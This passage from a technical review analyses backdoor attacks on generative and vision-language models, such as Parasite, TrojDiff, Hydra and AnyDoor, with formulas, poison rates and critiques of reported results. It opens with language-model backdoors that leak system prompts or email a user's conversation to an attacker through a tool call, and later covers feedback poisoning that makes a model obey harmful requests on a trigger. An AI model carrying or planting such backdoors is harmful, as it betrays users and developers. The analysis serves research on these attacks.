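A model can also output exact text it has never memorised, if that text is in its input. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, trained models to reveal their system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer writes for a chatbot, once the input passed a certain length. The poisoned examples used ten common system prompts, each repeated word for word in the answer. The models learned to copy whatever system prompt was present, so the backdoor also revealed prompts that had not appeared in training.

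The weights then store only a short rule, however long the text is. Copying avoids the memory problem that made the 1,000-character key fail, but the attacker can't choose the words, because the developer wrote the prompt. In a second attack, Wen and colleagues combined copying with a fixed target. The model writes a tool call that emails the user's conversation so far to the attacker's address, which is fixed during training. They present this as a proof of concept and note that its reliability in leaking a full conversation depends on the model and the set-up.

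## Targets chosen after training

The backdoor that copies a system prompt stores only a rule, and the text it outputs comes from the input. An attacker who wants to choose a target after training must also specify it through the input, because once the weights are fixed, only the input can change between attacks.

To be able to produce any one of k targets with the same weights, an attacker needs at least k inputs that the model maps to different outputs. The input must therefore carry at least log₂ k bits of information about the target, however large the model is.

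| The target can be any | Possibilities | Bits the input must carry |
|---|---|---|
| of eight pictures stored in the weights | 8 | 3 |
| letter of the English alphabet | 26 | 4.7 |
| of 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 10 |
| 32×32 drawing in pure black and white | 2^1,024 | 1,024 |
| 32×32 colour image | 2^24,576 | 24,576 |

The weights can't supply the bits that specify a target chosen after training, but they can reduce the number needed. If a model has learned the shapes of letters, the input only has to specify which letter to draw, whereas describing the finished picture pixel by pixel would take thousands of bits. For a picture unlike anything in the training data, the input has to describe nearly all of it.

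Some inputs hold too little information to specify an arbitrary image. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reads at most 75 tokens of a prompt, from a vocabulary of about 49,000, so a prompt carries less than 1,200 bits. That is enough to select from a vast number of targets but not to specify an arbitrary 32×32 colour image. A 512×512 input image can hold 6.3 million bits, which helps explain why attackers who want to choose target images after training use models that take images as input.

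### Several fixed targets in one model

The simplest way to let the attacker choose a target after training is to plant several backdoors, as Struppek and colleagues did with their 32 trigger characters. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes a version for text-to-image models in which each backdoor redirects the picture to another concept only when the prompt contains both a particular concept and a trigger token. The difficulty is keeping several of these backdoors working without destabilising the model.

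An attacker can add a second target with little loss of image quality. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, the attacker learns a faint trigger pattern together with the backdoor. The attacker freezes the model and adjusts the pattern until starting noise that contains it leads to the target, then trains the model on that pattern, and repeats both steps. On CIFAR-10, a model with two trigger-target pairs had an FID of 13.8, compared with 12.8 for a clean model. Its MSE was 0.0044 for one target and 0.000002 for the other.

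The same paper backdoors a diffusion model that fills in the masked part of a photo. A small network generates the trigger from the masked photo, the mask and the target picture. The error was 0.0014 for a hat target and 0.0021 for a shoe target, and clean quality hardly changed. An attacker could give the trigger network a third picture as the target, but the diffusion model has only learned to output the first two.

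Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MixBridge*, found much more interference. They attacked a bridge model, which learns a path from an input image to an output image instead of starting from pure noise. Their model normally sharpens low-resolution faces. They planted up to three backdoors, each with its trigger in a different part of the image. Each backdoor had ten target pictures, either of one person's face or from one of two pornographic collections, and they paired each training photo with the target closest to it in pixel values.

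Qin and colleagues argue that a single network blends these tasks together. Training with a squared error makes the network predict the average of the directions that the different tasks call for. The directions are gradients of log-probabilities, so averaging them amounts to multiplying the probabilities:

p̃(x_t | x_0) ∝ ∏_i p(x_t | x_0, i)^{w_i}

Here i indexes the ordinary task and the backdoors, and w_i is the probability of task i given the images involved. The result is a weighted geometric mean, which can lie far from all the distributions it combines. But if the trigger is easy to recognise, the weight on the right task is close to 1 and the other distributions barely affect the result, so the theorem doesn't prove that a single network must fail.

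Their remedy is to train a separate network for each task and then a router that sets how much each network contributes, based on the input. The published success rates are averages over all three backdoors, even for models trained on only one or two. A clean model never produced any of the targets, so dividing each average by the share of backdoors planted gives a rough success rate for the planted ones. The ranges below cover different choices of backdoor.

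| Backdoors planted | Single network: success | Single network: clean FID | MixBridge: success | MixBridge: clean FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90–98% | 133–136 | 99–100% | 41–42 |
| 2 | 78–94% | 143–160 | 91–96% | 61–64 |
| 3 | 61% | 161 | 96% | 72 |

A single network without a backdoor had an FID of 73, so most of the damage to clean quality came with the first backdoor. The success rate fell mainly as more backdoors were added. MixBridge avoided both problems, but it uses four networks for three backdoors, and a single network of the same total size might have done better than the smaller one tested. The approach also scales badly, since 26 backdoors would need 27 networks.

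### Selecting any class

A model can hold many more targets if their triggers share a structure. Researchers first studied this in classifiers, where every possible target is a label. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) described a network that takes the attacker's chosen label and generates a trigger for it.

Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, developed this idea further, although they present their attack as the first that can reach any class. Their generator g takes the wanted class c and an image x, and the triggered image is

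T(c, x) = x + g(c, x)

No pixel value changes by more than 0.05. The classifier f trains on clean and triggered images together, minimising

Σ L(f(x), y) + α·Σ L(f(T(c, x)), c)

where L is the usual classification loss, y is the true label and α sets the weight of the backdoor. The generator trains to make the second sum small, with a reward for patterns that spread over the whole image. Doan and colleagues refresh the generator only once per epoch, because training converges slowly if the triggers change at every step.

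On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes (7.6 bits), triggers produced the chosen class 99.9% of the time at a 10% poison rate, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.4 percentage points. Doan and colleagues also tried a separate patch for every class, which succeeded 0.3% of the time at the same poison rate. At a 50% poison rate, the patches succeeded 95% of the time, but clean accuracy fell by 5 percentage points.

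Some of Marksman's success may not depend on the backdoor. Its generator learns small changes that push an image into a chosen class, as adversarial attacks do, and Doan and colleagues suspect that its triggers are related to adversarial examples. Testing the triggers on a clean classifier would show how much the backdoor adds.

In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) apply the counting argument almost literally. They stamp a 30-bit code on the image as a small black-and-white grid, and the code determines which of 1,000 classes the classifier outputs. To assign the codes, they take another network's features for each class and reduce them to 30 numbers. Each bit records whether one of these numbers is above or below the centre, so classes that look alike have similar codes.

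This attacker can only plant data, so the number of poisoned images matters. With 2,000 poisoned images, two per class, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random patterns for each class. The attack's patterns share structure across classes, which lets the model apply what it learns about one class to others. For 100 classes with one poisoned image each, success rose from almost nothing to over 70% as Schneider and colleagues added poisoned images to the other 900 classes.

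The structure also has a drawback. With 8,000 poisoned images, the random patterns worked every time, but the codes worked only 95.7% of the time because the model couldn't tell some classes' codes apart. If the 1,000 codes had been random 30-bit strings, the chance of any two being identical would have been about 1 in 2,000, so the clashes must come from basing the codes on features, which is also what makes them easy to learn. With 12,000 poisoned images, success fell from 92% for 4,000 classes to 47% for 6,000.

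All these attackers choose from a list of classes fixed before training, since a classifier can't output a class it doesn't have. An attacker who wants a model to output a picture nobody had thought of during training needs a different kind of backdoor.

### Parasite: the target inside the input image

Parasite attacks image-to-image generation, where the user supplies a picture as well as a prompt. The sampler adds noise to the picture, up to a level the user sets, and denoises it from there, so the result keeps some of the original composition.

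To hide the target y in an ordinary-looking picture x, the carrier, Chen and colleagues use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient for its strength. The rule is

x' = IDCT(DCT(x) + λ·f(x, y))

The function f chooses suitable frequencies in x and works out how to change their coefficients to encode y, λ is the hiding strength, and IDCT turns the coefficients back into pixels. Chen and colleagues contrast this with attacks that overlay a trigger on the pixels directly. But the DCT is linear, so the same rule can be written as

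x' = x + λ·IDCT(f(x, y))

which adds a faint pattern to the pixels after all. The pattern evidently keeps the target's shape, because the outline of the hidden character becomes visible in the carrier when λ is high.

During training, x' goes through the usual noising process, x_t = √ᾱ_t·x' + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε. For a clean image the network still has to predict ε. For an image with a hidden target it has to predict

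ε_y = (x_t − √ᾱ_t·y) / √(1−ᾱ_t)

This is the noise that would have produced the same x_t if the original image had been y. Solving x_t = √ᾱ_t·y + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_y for ε_y confirms this. The network therefore learns to treat a noisy carrier as a noisy copy of the hidden target.

The effect on sampling follows in a few lines. Before it adds fresh noise, the standard sampler moves x_t to the mean

μ = (1/√α_t)·(x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε)

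If the network predicts ε_y instead of ε, the mean becomes μ', and the difference is

μ' − μ = (β_t / (√α_t·√(1−ᾱ_t)))·(ε − ε_y)

Putting the formula for x_t into the definition of ε_y gives ε_y = ε + (√ᾱ_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·(x' − y). Therefore

μ' − μ = (β_t·√ᾱ_t / (√α_t·(1−ᾱ_t)))·(y − x')

The factor in front is always positive, so every step moves the picture away from the carrier and towards the target. Suppose a pixel is −0.4 in the carrier and 0.8 in the target, a gap of 1.2. At step 370 of Ho and colleagues' schedule, the factor is about 0.005, so the pixel shifts by 0.006. At the last step, ᾱ_1 = α_1 and β_1 = 1−ᾱ_1, so the factor is exactly 1 and the sampler closes the whole gap.

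This proves that the sampler reaches y if the network predicts ε_y, but not that the network can predict it. BadDiffusion always used the same y, so the weights could store it. In Parasite, y changes between training examples, and the network has to infer it from the faint pattern in x_t. When several targets are consistent with x_t, the squared error favours their average.

Training on varied targets lets the attacker choose a target after training. *Gungnir* (2025) also trains an image-to-image model on a residual between the noisy input and a target, but its trigger is the style of the input picture and its target is fixed. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) embed an invisible watermark in a photo to make an editing model output a predefined picture. Their watermark only activates the backdoor, whereas Parasite's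 hidden pattern also specifies the output.

### Hiding strength, poison and noise

Parasite used 20,000 pictures generated from everyday captions as clean training data. The hidden targets were either a single picture of a hat, 26 English letters or 26 Chinese characters, and a further test used digits. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a related model, Realistic Vision 4.0, needed only one pass through the data. Success rates were above 97% even for characters not in the training set, and two defences built for diffusion models detected none of the attacks.

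At a hiding strength λ of 0.25, the hidden character is easy to see in the carrier, and below 0.1 it is nearly invisible. But at 0.01 the quality of the model's ordinary pictures collapsed. Chen and colleagues think the model could no longer detect the hidden information. That would explain the collapse, because a network that can't tell carriers from clean images would get contradictory training answers, ε for some and ε_y for others, and learn a compromise that is wrong for both.

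A poison rate of 5% was enough for a high success rate. Higher rates made little difference until 45%, where the model overfitted badly and sometimes failed to generate any picture.

The amount of noise the sampler adds to the input matters more to an attacker. At a setting of 0.2, the target was clearly visible in the output. At 0.4 and 0.6 it was recognisable but had begun to merge with the background, and above 0.8 it was gone and the output looked like a normal picture. The target disappears because, on Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, the input image and its hidden pattern keep about 87% of their strength at 0.2 but only 19% at 0.8, while the noise roughly doubles. The attack would probably fail if a user chose a high setting to change a photo thoroughly.

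### Can the attacker really choose any output?

Chen and colleagues describe Parasite as "allowing attackers to generate any desired output". Their experiments support a much narrower claim, that a model trained on one type of character can also draw characters of that type that were absent from its training data.

For some of the tests, it is unclear what counts as a target the model hasn't seen. English has only 26 letters, so if the training set contained all of them, a new target must have been a new drawing of a familiar letter, or perhaps a lower-case one. The same problem applies to digits. Chinese characters are the clearest case of unseen targets, because 26 is a tiny fraction of them, but they share many strokes and components.

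By the counting argument, choosing a digit takes 3.3 bits, and choosing one of about 3,500 common Chinese characters takes 12. Reproducing the exact shape of a hand-drawn character takes more, perhaps hundreds of bits. The paper doesn't state its criterion for success, so it is unclear whether the attacker controls the shape or only which character appears. Either way, the attacker controls far fewer bits than the millions in an arbitrary picture of the size these models generate.

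The loss works for any y, so a model trained on hidden photographs might learn to recover them. I expect this to be much harder than recovering characters, because a photograph has fine detail everywhere that overlaps with the carrier's own, while a character's few bold strokes stand out. A simple first test would be to hide a face or a landscape in the input of a model trained only on characters.

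### Choosing a target or revealing a hidden picture

When the target is chosen after training, information about it has to arrive through the input. Parasite's model could therefore be said to reveal a picture already in the input rather than produce a target of the attacker's choice, and this is true to some extent of every target chosen later. Comparing its output with a clean model's output on the same input shows what the backdoor adds.

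*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on vision-language models, which describe images in words. In each poisoned training example, the attacker pastes a small picture into the top-left corner of a photo and replaces the photo's caption with one for the small picture. The small picture is different each time, so the model learns to describe whatever picture is pasted in the corner and ignore the rest of the photo. After training, the attacker can choose a new caption and paste in a picture that fits it.

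The attack succeeded 92% of the time on LLaVA-1.6, an open model, with small pictures that were not used in training. An attack counted as successful if the output was close in meaning to the target caption, with a cosine similarity above 0.6. When the model was given only the small picture, its output met this threshold 90% of the time, so the attack can't be expected to score much higher than 92%. Two attacks that tie each trigger to a fixed caption scored 98% and 100% on trigger-caption pairs from their training data, but 0% on a held-out pair.

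A clean model passed the same test 43% of the time. It often described the small picture because it was there, so the backdoor accounts for only about half of the success with visible triggers.

Lin and colleagues then replaced the small picture with faint noise. They searched for noise δ that a public image encoder Φ would map to nearly the same features as the visible picture, by minimising the average over many photos x of

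‖Φ(x with δ added) − Φ(x with the small picture pasted in)‖

The backdoored model followed these hidden triggers 86% of the time, and the clean model less than 2%. Both models have the same image encoder, because it stayed frozen during fine-tuning. If the noise had reproduced the picture's features perfectly, the clean model should have followed it about as often as it followed the visible picture. The match must therefore be partial, and the backdoor seems to have made the model respond to a much weaker resemblance than the clean model does.

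The attack also worked beyond the collection of small pictures used in training. Lin and colleagues took 200 captions from a different dataset, generated a picture for each with a text-to-image model, and turned the pictures into hidden triggers. The noise version succeeded 84% of the time. This is better evidence than Parasite's new characters that the attacker can choose targets freely, although the attacker controls only the caption's meaning, not its exact words.

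A caption also contains much less information than a picture. The noise covers 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, and each value can change by up to 16 levels in either direction, so it can hold about 62,000 bits. A twenty-word caption needs only a few hundred bits, so the trigger can work even if it encodes the caption very inefficiently.

For Parasite, Chen and colleagues report no success rate for a clean model. At a low noise setting, a clean image-to-image model keeps most of its input, so it would probably keep some trace of the hidden pattern. The backdoor adds the ability to turn that trace into a clear picture. This is still a backdoor in the ordinary sense, since the user sees a normal photo go in and the attacker's picture come out, but the model can show only what the input describes or what it has learned to fill in.

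### Two hard cases for the definition

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, produced behaviour very similar to a backdoor's without changing any weights. Their attack, AnyDoor, adds one pattern A to every image the model sees. When the user's question contains a trigger word, the model outputs the attacker's sentence, and otherwise it is supposed to answer normally. The attacker finds A by minimising the average of

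w_1·L(M(V + A, Q_trigger), target) + w_2·L(M(V + A, Q), M(V, Q))

over a sample of images V and questions Q. M is the model's answer, Q_trigger is the question with the trigger word added, L measures how far an answer is from the wanted one, and w_1 and w_2 are weights. The first term produces the target, and the second keeps the other answers as they were.

With the pattern confined to a six-pixel border, LLaVA-1.5 output a preset sentence exactly in 89.5% of triggered tests. The rate was 90% for a shorter phrase but only 46.5% for a line of code that calls a function to delete an account. Across ten random combinations of trigger and target, the average was 65%. Many answers also changed when there was no trigger. Their overlap with the original answers was 45 on BLEU, where 100 means identical wording.

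The attacker can change the target after training by computing a new pattern, so the target arrives through the input, as the counting argument requires. Lu and colleagues call this a backdoor because the attacker can set it up at one time and activate it at another, for example by sticking the pattern on a robot's camera and saying the trigger word later. But the attacker doesn't alter the weights, so AnyDoor better fits the definition of an adversarial example, though an unusual one that a word switches on. The model contains no planted behaviour for a defender to find by inspecting or retraining it.

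A trigger that makes a language model obey any request is a hard case for a different reason. The attack clearly alters the model's weights, but its target is less clear. Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted such a backdoor by poisoning the human feedback used to train a model, so that a trigger word made it comply with harmful requests in general. The trained behaviour, compliance, is fixed, and the trigger only switches it on. The attacker can describe the wanted output in ordinary words long after training, and the model produces it using its existing ability to follow instructions.

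The output of such an attack therefore counts as a target chosen after training. Zhai and colleagues' safety bypass also belongs in this category, although they list it with fixed targets such as a brand name. In both attacks the trigger word stays the same, whereas Parasite's hidden pattern changes with every target.

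## How target complexity affects attack success and output quality

Papers tend to use "complexity" for several unrelated things. A target may contain fine visual detail, need a long description, cover a whole class of pictures or lie far from anything in the training data. An attacker may also want to implant many targets in one model. A model that easily copies one detailed picture may still perform poorly on five hundred simple swaps.

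The measure of success usually changes with the target too. Papers use MSE for a single image and ASR for a class, and an MSE of 0.0001 can't be compared with an ASR of 98%. Even scores on the same measure need adjusting before they can be compared across targets.

### Detail in a single picture

In BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues compare five small target images fairly directly, using the same model, triggers and poison rates. The targets are a shoe, a hat, a plain box in one corner, and two copies of the trigger's pattern, one in the trigger's position and one shifted towards the upper left. They suggest that complex targets "may not be more challenging" for their attack, but their data support this only after a correction to the MSE.

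Raw MSE misleads because the targets start from different places. When a clean model receives the trigger, its outputs have an MSE of 0.106 against the corner box and 0.338 against the shoe. For random outputs X and a fixed target y, the average error splits into two parts:

average of ‖X − y‖² = variance of X + ‖mean of X − y‖²

The first part is the same for every target. The second is large when the target's pixels are far from those of an average photo, however simple the target is. At an MSE of 0.1, the model has therefore learned almost nothing about the box but has removed about 70% of the error for the shoe.

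Dividing each MSE by the clean model's score gives the share of the original error that remains. If every triggered output is either a perfect copy or a complete miss, this is also the share of misses. At a 5% poison rate, the results were:

| Target | Grey box trigger: MSE | Error remaining | Stop sign trigger: MSE | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner box | 0.053 | 50% | 0.072 | 68% |
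| Trigger pattern, same place | 0.062 | 51% | 0.068 | 46% |
| Trigger pattern, shifted | 0.051 | 42% | 0.057 | 38% |
| Shoe | 0.102 | 30% | 0.166 | 49% |
| Hat | 0.158 | 66% | 0.080 | 33% |

With the grey box trigger, the shoe target's raw MSE is about twice the corner box target's, but the shoe has the smallest share of error remaining. Structural similarity is a useful check because it needs no correction: a clean model scores close to zero for all five targets. For both triggers, it ranks the targets in the same order as the corrected errors, apart from one near tie.

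The ranking of the targets depends on the trigger. The hat did worst with the grey box and best with the stop sign. The results at a 5% poison rate are also unstable. Elsewhere in the paper, Chou and colleagues report an MSE of 0.0735 for the hat with the same trigger, poison rate and number of epochs, which would leave 30% of the error instead of 66%. Both figures are supposed to be averages of three runs, yet they differ by as much as the best and worst targets do.

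The differences between targets are clearer in stronger attacks. At a 10% poison rate, the shoe had the smallest share of its original error remaining with both triggers (1.8% and 1.1%), and the unshifted copy of the trigger pattern had the largest (5.0% and 6.4%). Models also learned the hat faster than the corner box. With the grey box trigger and a 20% poison rate, the raw errors after ten epochs were similar, at 0.084 for the hat and 0.076 for the box, but 35% of the original error remained for the hat and 72% for the box. After twenty epochs, 3% remained for the hat and 37% for the box.

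Storage is unlikely to be a constraint for pictures this small, whether plain or detailed, because a 32-by-32 colour image holds at most 24,576 bits and the network has tens of millions of weights. The faster learning may come from contrast, since a target far from the average photo causes larger errors at first, and larger errors give a stronger training signal. To separate the effect of contrast from that of detail, researchers could scramble the hat's pixels, which would keep their values but destroy the object, and check whether the model learns the scrambled picture as quickly.

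Simple targets sometimes harmed ordinary images more than complex ones did. With the grey box trigger and a 90% poison rate, the FID was 55.4 for the corner box, 19.1 for the hat and 12.3 for the shoe. Chou and colleagues think colourful or complex targets keep the model from overfitting to them. But with the stop sign trigger at the same poison rate, the FID was between 7.2 and 8.0 for all five targets, including the corner box. A plain target was therefore harmful only when the trigger was also plain, and mainly at poison rates far higher than the attack needs.

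On the larger face model, at a 20% poison rate, less than 1% of the original error remained when the target was a picture of a cat, compared with 26% when it was the hat. But the two attacks also used different triggers, a pair of eyeglasses for the cat and a grey box for the hat. Given how much the trigger mattered on the small images, the difference in error may have little to do with the targets.

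### From digits to Chinese characters

Parasite, the attack that hides its target in an input photo, allows a comparison between line drawings. Chen and colleagues tested digits, English letters and Chinese characters, in order of increasing complexity. They separated characters that appeared in the training data from new ones:

| Drawing | Stable Diffusion 1.5: seen | New | Realistic Vision 4.0: seen | New |
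|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.7% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| English letters | 98.6% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.4% |
| Chinese characters | 98.1% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 98.1% |

They conclude that success falls as the lines become more complex. For new characters, it does fall on both models, but only by 1.0 percentage point on one and 0.4 on the other. For characters seen in training, success on Realistic Vision rises slightly with complexity.

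The table has no error bars, and the paper doesn't give the number of test images or the criterion for success. If trials are independent, a fall from 98.6% to 97.6% is twice its standard error only with about 1,500 images per rate, and a fall from 98.5% to 98.1% only with more than 8,000. Because success rates are so close to 100%, the change is easier to see in the failure rate, which rose from 1.4% to 2.4% on Stable Diffusion. That increase of about 70% would matter if a larger test confirmed it.

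Even if the trend were confirmed, it would have two possible causes. Chinese characters have more strokes than digits, but there are also thousands of them rather than ten, so the model has to distinguish many more possibilities. Chen and colleagues could separate these causes by comparing ten simple Chinese characters with ten intricate ones.

Attacks that targeted a single fixed image of a hat succeeded 99.1% of the time on Stable Diffusion and 98.4% on Realistic Vision. The Realistic Vision rate is lower than the rate for Chinese characters seen in training, although the model had only one hat image to learn. Clean output quality also shows no trend with target complexity. FID was highest for English letters on both models, but the scores for digits and Chinese characters were within 1.2 points.

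### Longer descriptions

In Rickrolling the Artist, the attacker describes the target image in words. Describing a whole scene instead of a single object shouldn't make the backdoor much harder to plant, because the text encoder pads every prompt to the same number of tokens. Its output for "a cat" is the same size as its output for a forty-word description of a scene, and in both cases the backdoored encoder has to learn to reproduce one fixed set of numbers.

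A long target description is more likely to cause errors later, when the denoiser must render everything in it. Clean models often omit parts of complicated prompts, so a missing object doesn't necessarily mean the backdoor failed. A fair test compares the backdoored model's output with that of a clean model given the attacker's description directly.

One of the measures that Struppek and colleagues use can't detect such losses at all. They call it a z-score, and it compares how similar the encoder's outputs are for different prompts with and without the trigger:

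z = (average similarity of triggered prompts − average similarity of clean prompts) / variance of the clean similarities

An ordinary z-score divides by the standard deviation, so these values are not comparable with z-scores elsewhere. The score is high when all triggered prompts lead to the same output. If the target is "a cat in a red hat riding a bicycle" but the encoder learns only "a cat", every triggered prompt would still give the same output, and the score would be as high as for a perfect attack.

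The similarity between the triggered output and the target's encoding is a better measure, but it reduces the description to one number, so a missing object, such as a bicycle, may lower it only slightly. BackdoorDM's method of asking GPT-4o about each item in a prompt would be more informative if researchers applied it to the attacker's description as well as the user's.

The length of the user's prompt is a separate matter from the complexity of the target. *Awakening the Hydra* found slightly lower attack success with complex user prompts than with simple ones, but its targets were single concepts, such as a sandwich, in both cases. Target length clearly matters for exact text, where a model that returned a random key of 100 characters failed at 1,000. Errors matter less in a picture, because a mistake in one part doesn't make the rest wrong.

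### One picture or a whole class

A class of pictures should take more learning than a single one, because the model has to produce varied examples. In TrojDiff, Chen and colleagues report that class targets raised the clean FID more than a single image of Mickey Mouse did. They suggest that learning a distribution takes up more of the model's capacity and leaves less for ordinary images. Their own averages support this in only some of the tests:

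| Dataset and sampler | No backdoor | Mickey Mouse | Class in the training data | Handwritten 8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 4.60 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 4.80 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 4.25 | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.82 |
| CelebA, standard | 5.88 | 5.80 | 5.65 | 5.55 |
| CelebA, DDIM | 6.29 | 6.40 | 6.08 | 6.28 |

The pattern they describe appears in the first row. In the second row, however, the horse target reduced output quality no more than the Mickey Mouse target did, and on CelebA both class targets gave a better FID than the single image. The standard sampler and DDIM share a training procedure, so a real loss of capacity should appear with both.

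On CelebA, the choice of trigger affected scores more than the choice of target. Each figure averages the results for the Hello Kitty and white patch triggers, and for the CelebA class with DDIM the two scores were 5.40 and 6.75. That gap of 1.35 is about four times the largest difference between targets in the same row. On CIFAR-10, scores differed more between targets than between triggers with both samplers.

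The amount of poison probably also differed. When the target is a class in the training data, TrojDiff adds the trigger to whichever members of that class appear in each training batch, which for horses is about one image in ten. For the digits and Mickey Mouse, it draws separate target images at every step. A comparison of targets should keep the number of triggered examples the same, because a difference in that number can be mistaken for a difference in the difficulty of the targets.

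ASR needs a correction too, much as MSE does. On a scale from the 10% expected by chance to the 90% of real horses that the classifier accepts, the standard sampler's results for horses become

- Hello Kitty trigger: (90.1 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 100%
- white patch trigger: (79.3 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 87%

With the white patch, then, the classifier's errors don't account for the whole gap between horses and digits.

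With the Hello Kitty trigger and DDIM, the horse attack's success rate was 0% after 20,000 training steps and 86% after 50,000. Chance would give 10%, so at 20,000 steps the triggered noise probably didn't produce recognisable pictures of anything.

### Targets unlike the training data

The handwritten 8s are far from anything in CIFAR-10 or CelebA, and their ASR of around 99% suggests that distance hardly matters. TrojDiff's attack precision, the measure of how many outputs resemble real examples of the class, gives a less favourable result. Chen and colleagues also computed it for real test images. Each cell below gives the average for triggered images, then for real ones:

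| Dataset and sampler | Class in the training data | Handwritten 8s |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 75.9% / 73.2% | 75.4% / 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 77.9% / 73.2% | 65.0% / 77.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 83.4% / 71.9% | 72.3% / 77.2% |
| CelebA, DDIM | 79.0% / 71.9% | 65.8% / 77.2% |

In all four rows, the familiar class (horses or faces) scores higher than real images, and the unfamiliar class (digits) scores lower. This is probably because the models were trained to generate horses and faces throughout their original training, but digits only during backdoor training. More training on digits might close the gap.

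The evidence that targets far from a model's normal outputs are harder to produce is therefore moderate, and it concerns the quality of the target more than whether the attack works. The effect also depends on the kind of target. Rawat and colleagues' image generators learned to copy a devil's face almost exactly, although they had never produced anything like it. To reproduce a single unfamiliar picture, a model only has to memorise it, but to generate an unfamiliar class, it has to learn how the members of that class vary.

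FID treats near and distant targets differently when a backdoor leaks. Suppose a share p of the pictures generated without the trigger show the target anyway. If μ_target is the average feature vector of the target pictures and μ_real that of the real ones, the leak shifts the overall average by p·(μ_target − μ_real). This contributes

p²·‖μ_target − μ_real‖²

to the first term of the FID. A target twice as far away contributes four times as much for the same leak. A few extra horses among CIFAR-10 images would barely register, whereas the same number of digits would raise the score noticeably. A higher FID for the digits could mean more leakage, or the same leakage of a more conspicuous target. Counting the target among untriggered outputs would distinguish the two, and it would also be easier to interpret.

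### Hundreds of targets in one model

The number of targets has a larger effect than their detail or breadth, at least for some attacks. Qin and colleagues' attack on an image-sharpening model became less successful when they increased the number of backdoors from one to three. *Awakening the Hydra* covers up to 500 concept swaps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, such as replacing sunglasses with a sandwich.

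The experiment simulates eight attackers who fine-tune or edit the same model in turn, all using the same method. They split a total of 50, 150, 250 or 500 pairs of concepts among them. The paper compares its own method, Hydra, with five others, including BAGM, which can attack either the text encoder or the image generator, and Nightshade, which poisons training images so that a model draws certain concepts wrongly even without a trigger.

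Human judges checked whether triggered pictures showed the target and whether ordinary pictures matched their prompts. With prompts from LAION, a collection of captioned web images, the results were:

| Method | Target shown, 50 pairs | 500 pairs | Ordinary prompts correct, 50 pairs | 500 pairs | Clean FID, 50 pairs | 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 78.3% | 25.8% | 60.1% | 22.4% | 40.1 | 80.9 |
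| Rickrolling | 74.2% | 62.7% | 91.3% | 80.8% | 21.4 | 22.5 |
| BAGM | 67.5% | 58.6% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| Nightshade | 81.8% | 86.7% | 83.2% | 59.1% | 22.1 | 21.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Hydra | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 18.9 | 20.1 |

A clean model scored 100% on ordinary prompts and had an FID of 18.7. EvilEdit's collapse is expected from its formula, because each edit also shifts other words. If these unwanted shifts point in random directions, their combined length grows with the square root of the number of edits, so 500 edits disturb an ordinary word about three times as much as 50 do, or ten times as much if the shifts point the same way.

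FID ignores the prompts, so it reveals little about whether pictures still match them. When Nightshade went from 50 to 500 pairs, its FID improved slightly, but the share of correct pictures for ordinary prompts fell from 83% to 59%. Nightshade was partly designed to cause this damage, so it is hard to compare fairly with methods that try to preserve ordinary prompts.

VillanDiffusion's row doesn't show how the number of targets affects the attack, because the attack already failed with 50 pairs. It may have failed because its text version, which was built to reproduce fixed pictures, was adapted to swap concepts.

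#### Why concepts interfere

The paper calls the breakdown "implosion" and explains it by conflicting training examples. Its model of the problem asks a text vector u to point in the same direction as the vector v_i of each picture paired with it, by minimising the sum of 1 − cos(u, v_i). When all the vectors have length one, the best u points along the sum of the v_i. If a single concept has k unrelated targets, with vectors at right angles, then

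cos(u, v_i) = 1/√k

The compromise has a similarity of 0.71 to each target when there are two targets and 0.35 when there are eight, so it does not closely resemble any of them. The trigger words are meant to prevent this by giving each target its own text vector, which works only if the encoder keeps those vectors distinct.

Hydra is designed to keep its K backdoors distinct. It first searches a list of rare words for triggers that bring the source concept close to its target while disturbing other concepts as little as possible. It then trains the text encoder together with a small classifier that has to identify which backdoor, if any, a prompt contains. Finally, it fine-tunes the image generator. The training data also include unrelated prompts that contain a trigger but are paired with normal pictures, so that a trigger alone doesn't produce the target.

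With 50 pairs, both parts contributed:

| Version | Target shown | Ordinary prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random triggers, ordinary fine-tuning | 76.1% | 74.0% |
| Chosen triggers, ordinary fine-tuning | 85.0% | 82.7% |
| Random triggers, Hydra's training | 92.5% | 45.3% |
| Chosen triggers, Hydra's training | 98.8% | 98.3% |

With random triggers, Hydra's training made the attack stronger but ruined more than half of the ordinary pictures. Well-chosen triggers removed nearly all of that damage. This supports the view that the main difficulty is keeping the backdoors separate, although the same comparison with 500 pairs would be a harder test.

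#### How far to trust the comparison

Later attacks, as well as the number of targets, can weaken a backdoor in this experiment. The first attacker's backdoors have to survive seven more rounds of changes, and each round makes more changes when there are 500 pairs. A separate test divided 50 pairs among six methods and changed only Hydra's place in the order. Hydra's backdoors worked 97.9% of the time when it went last and 89.2% when it went first. Later attacks can therefore lower the success rate by about nine percentage points without any increase in the number of targets.

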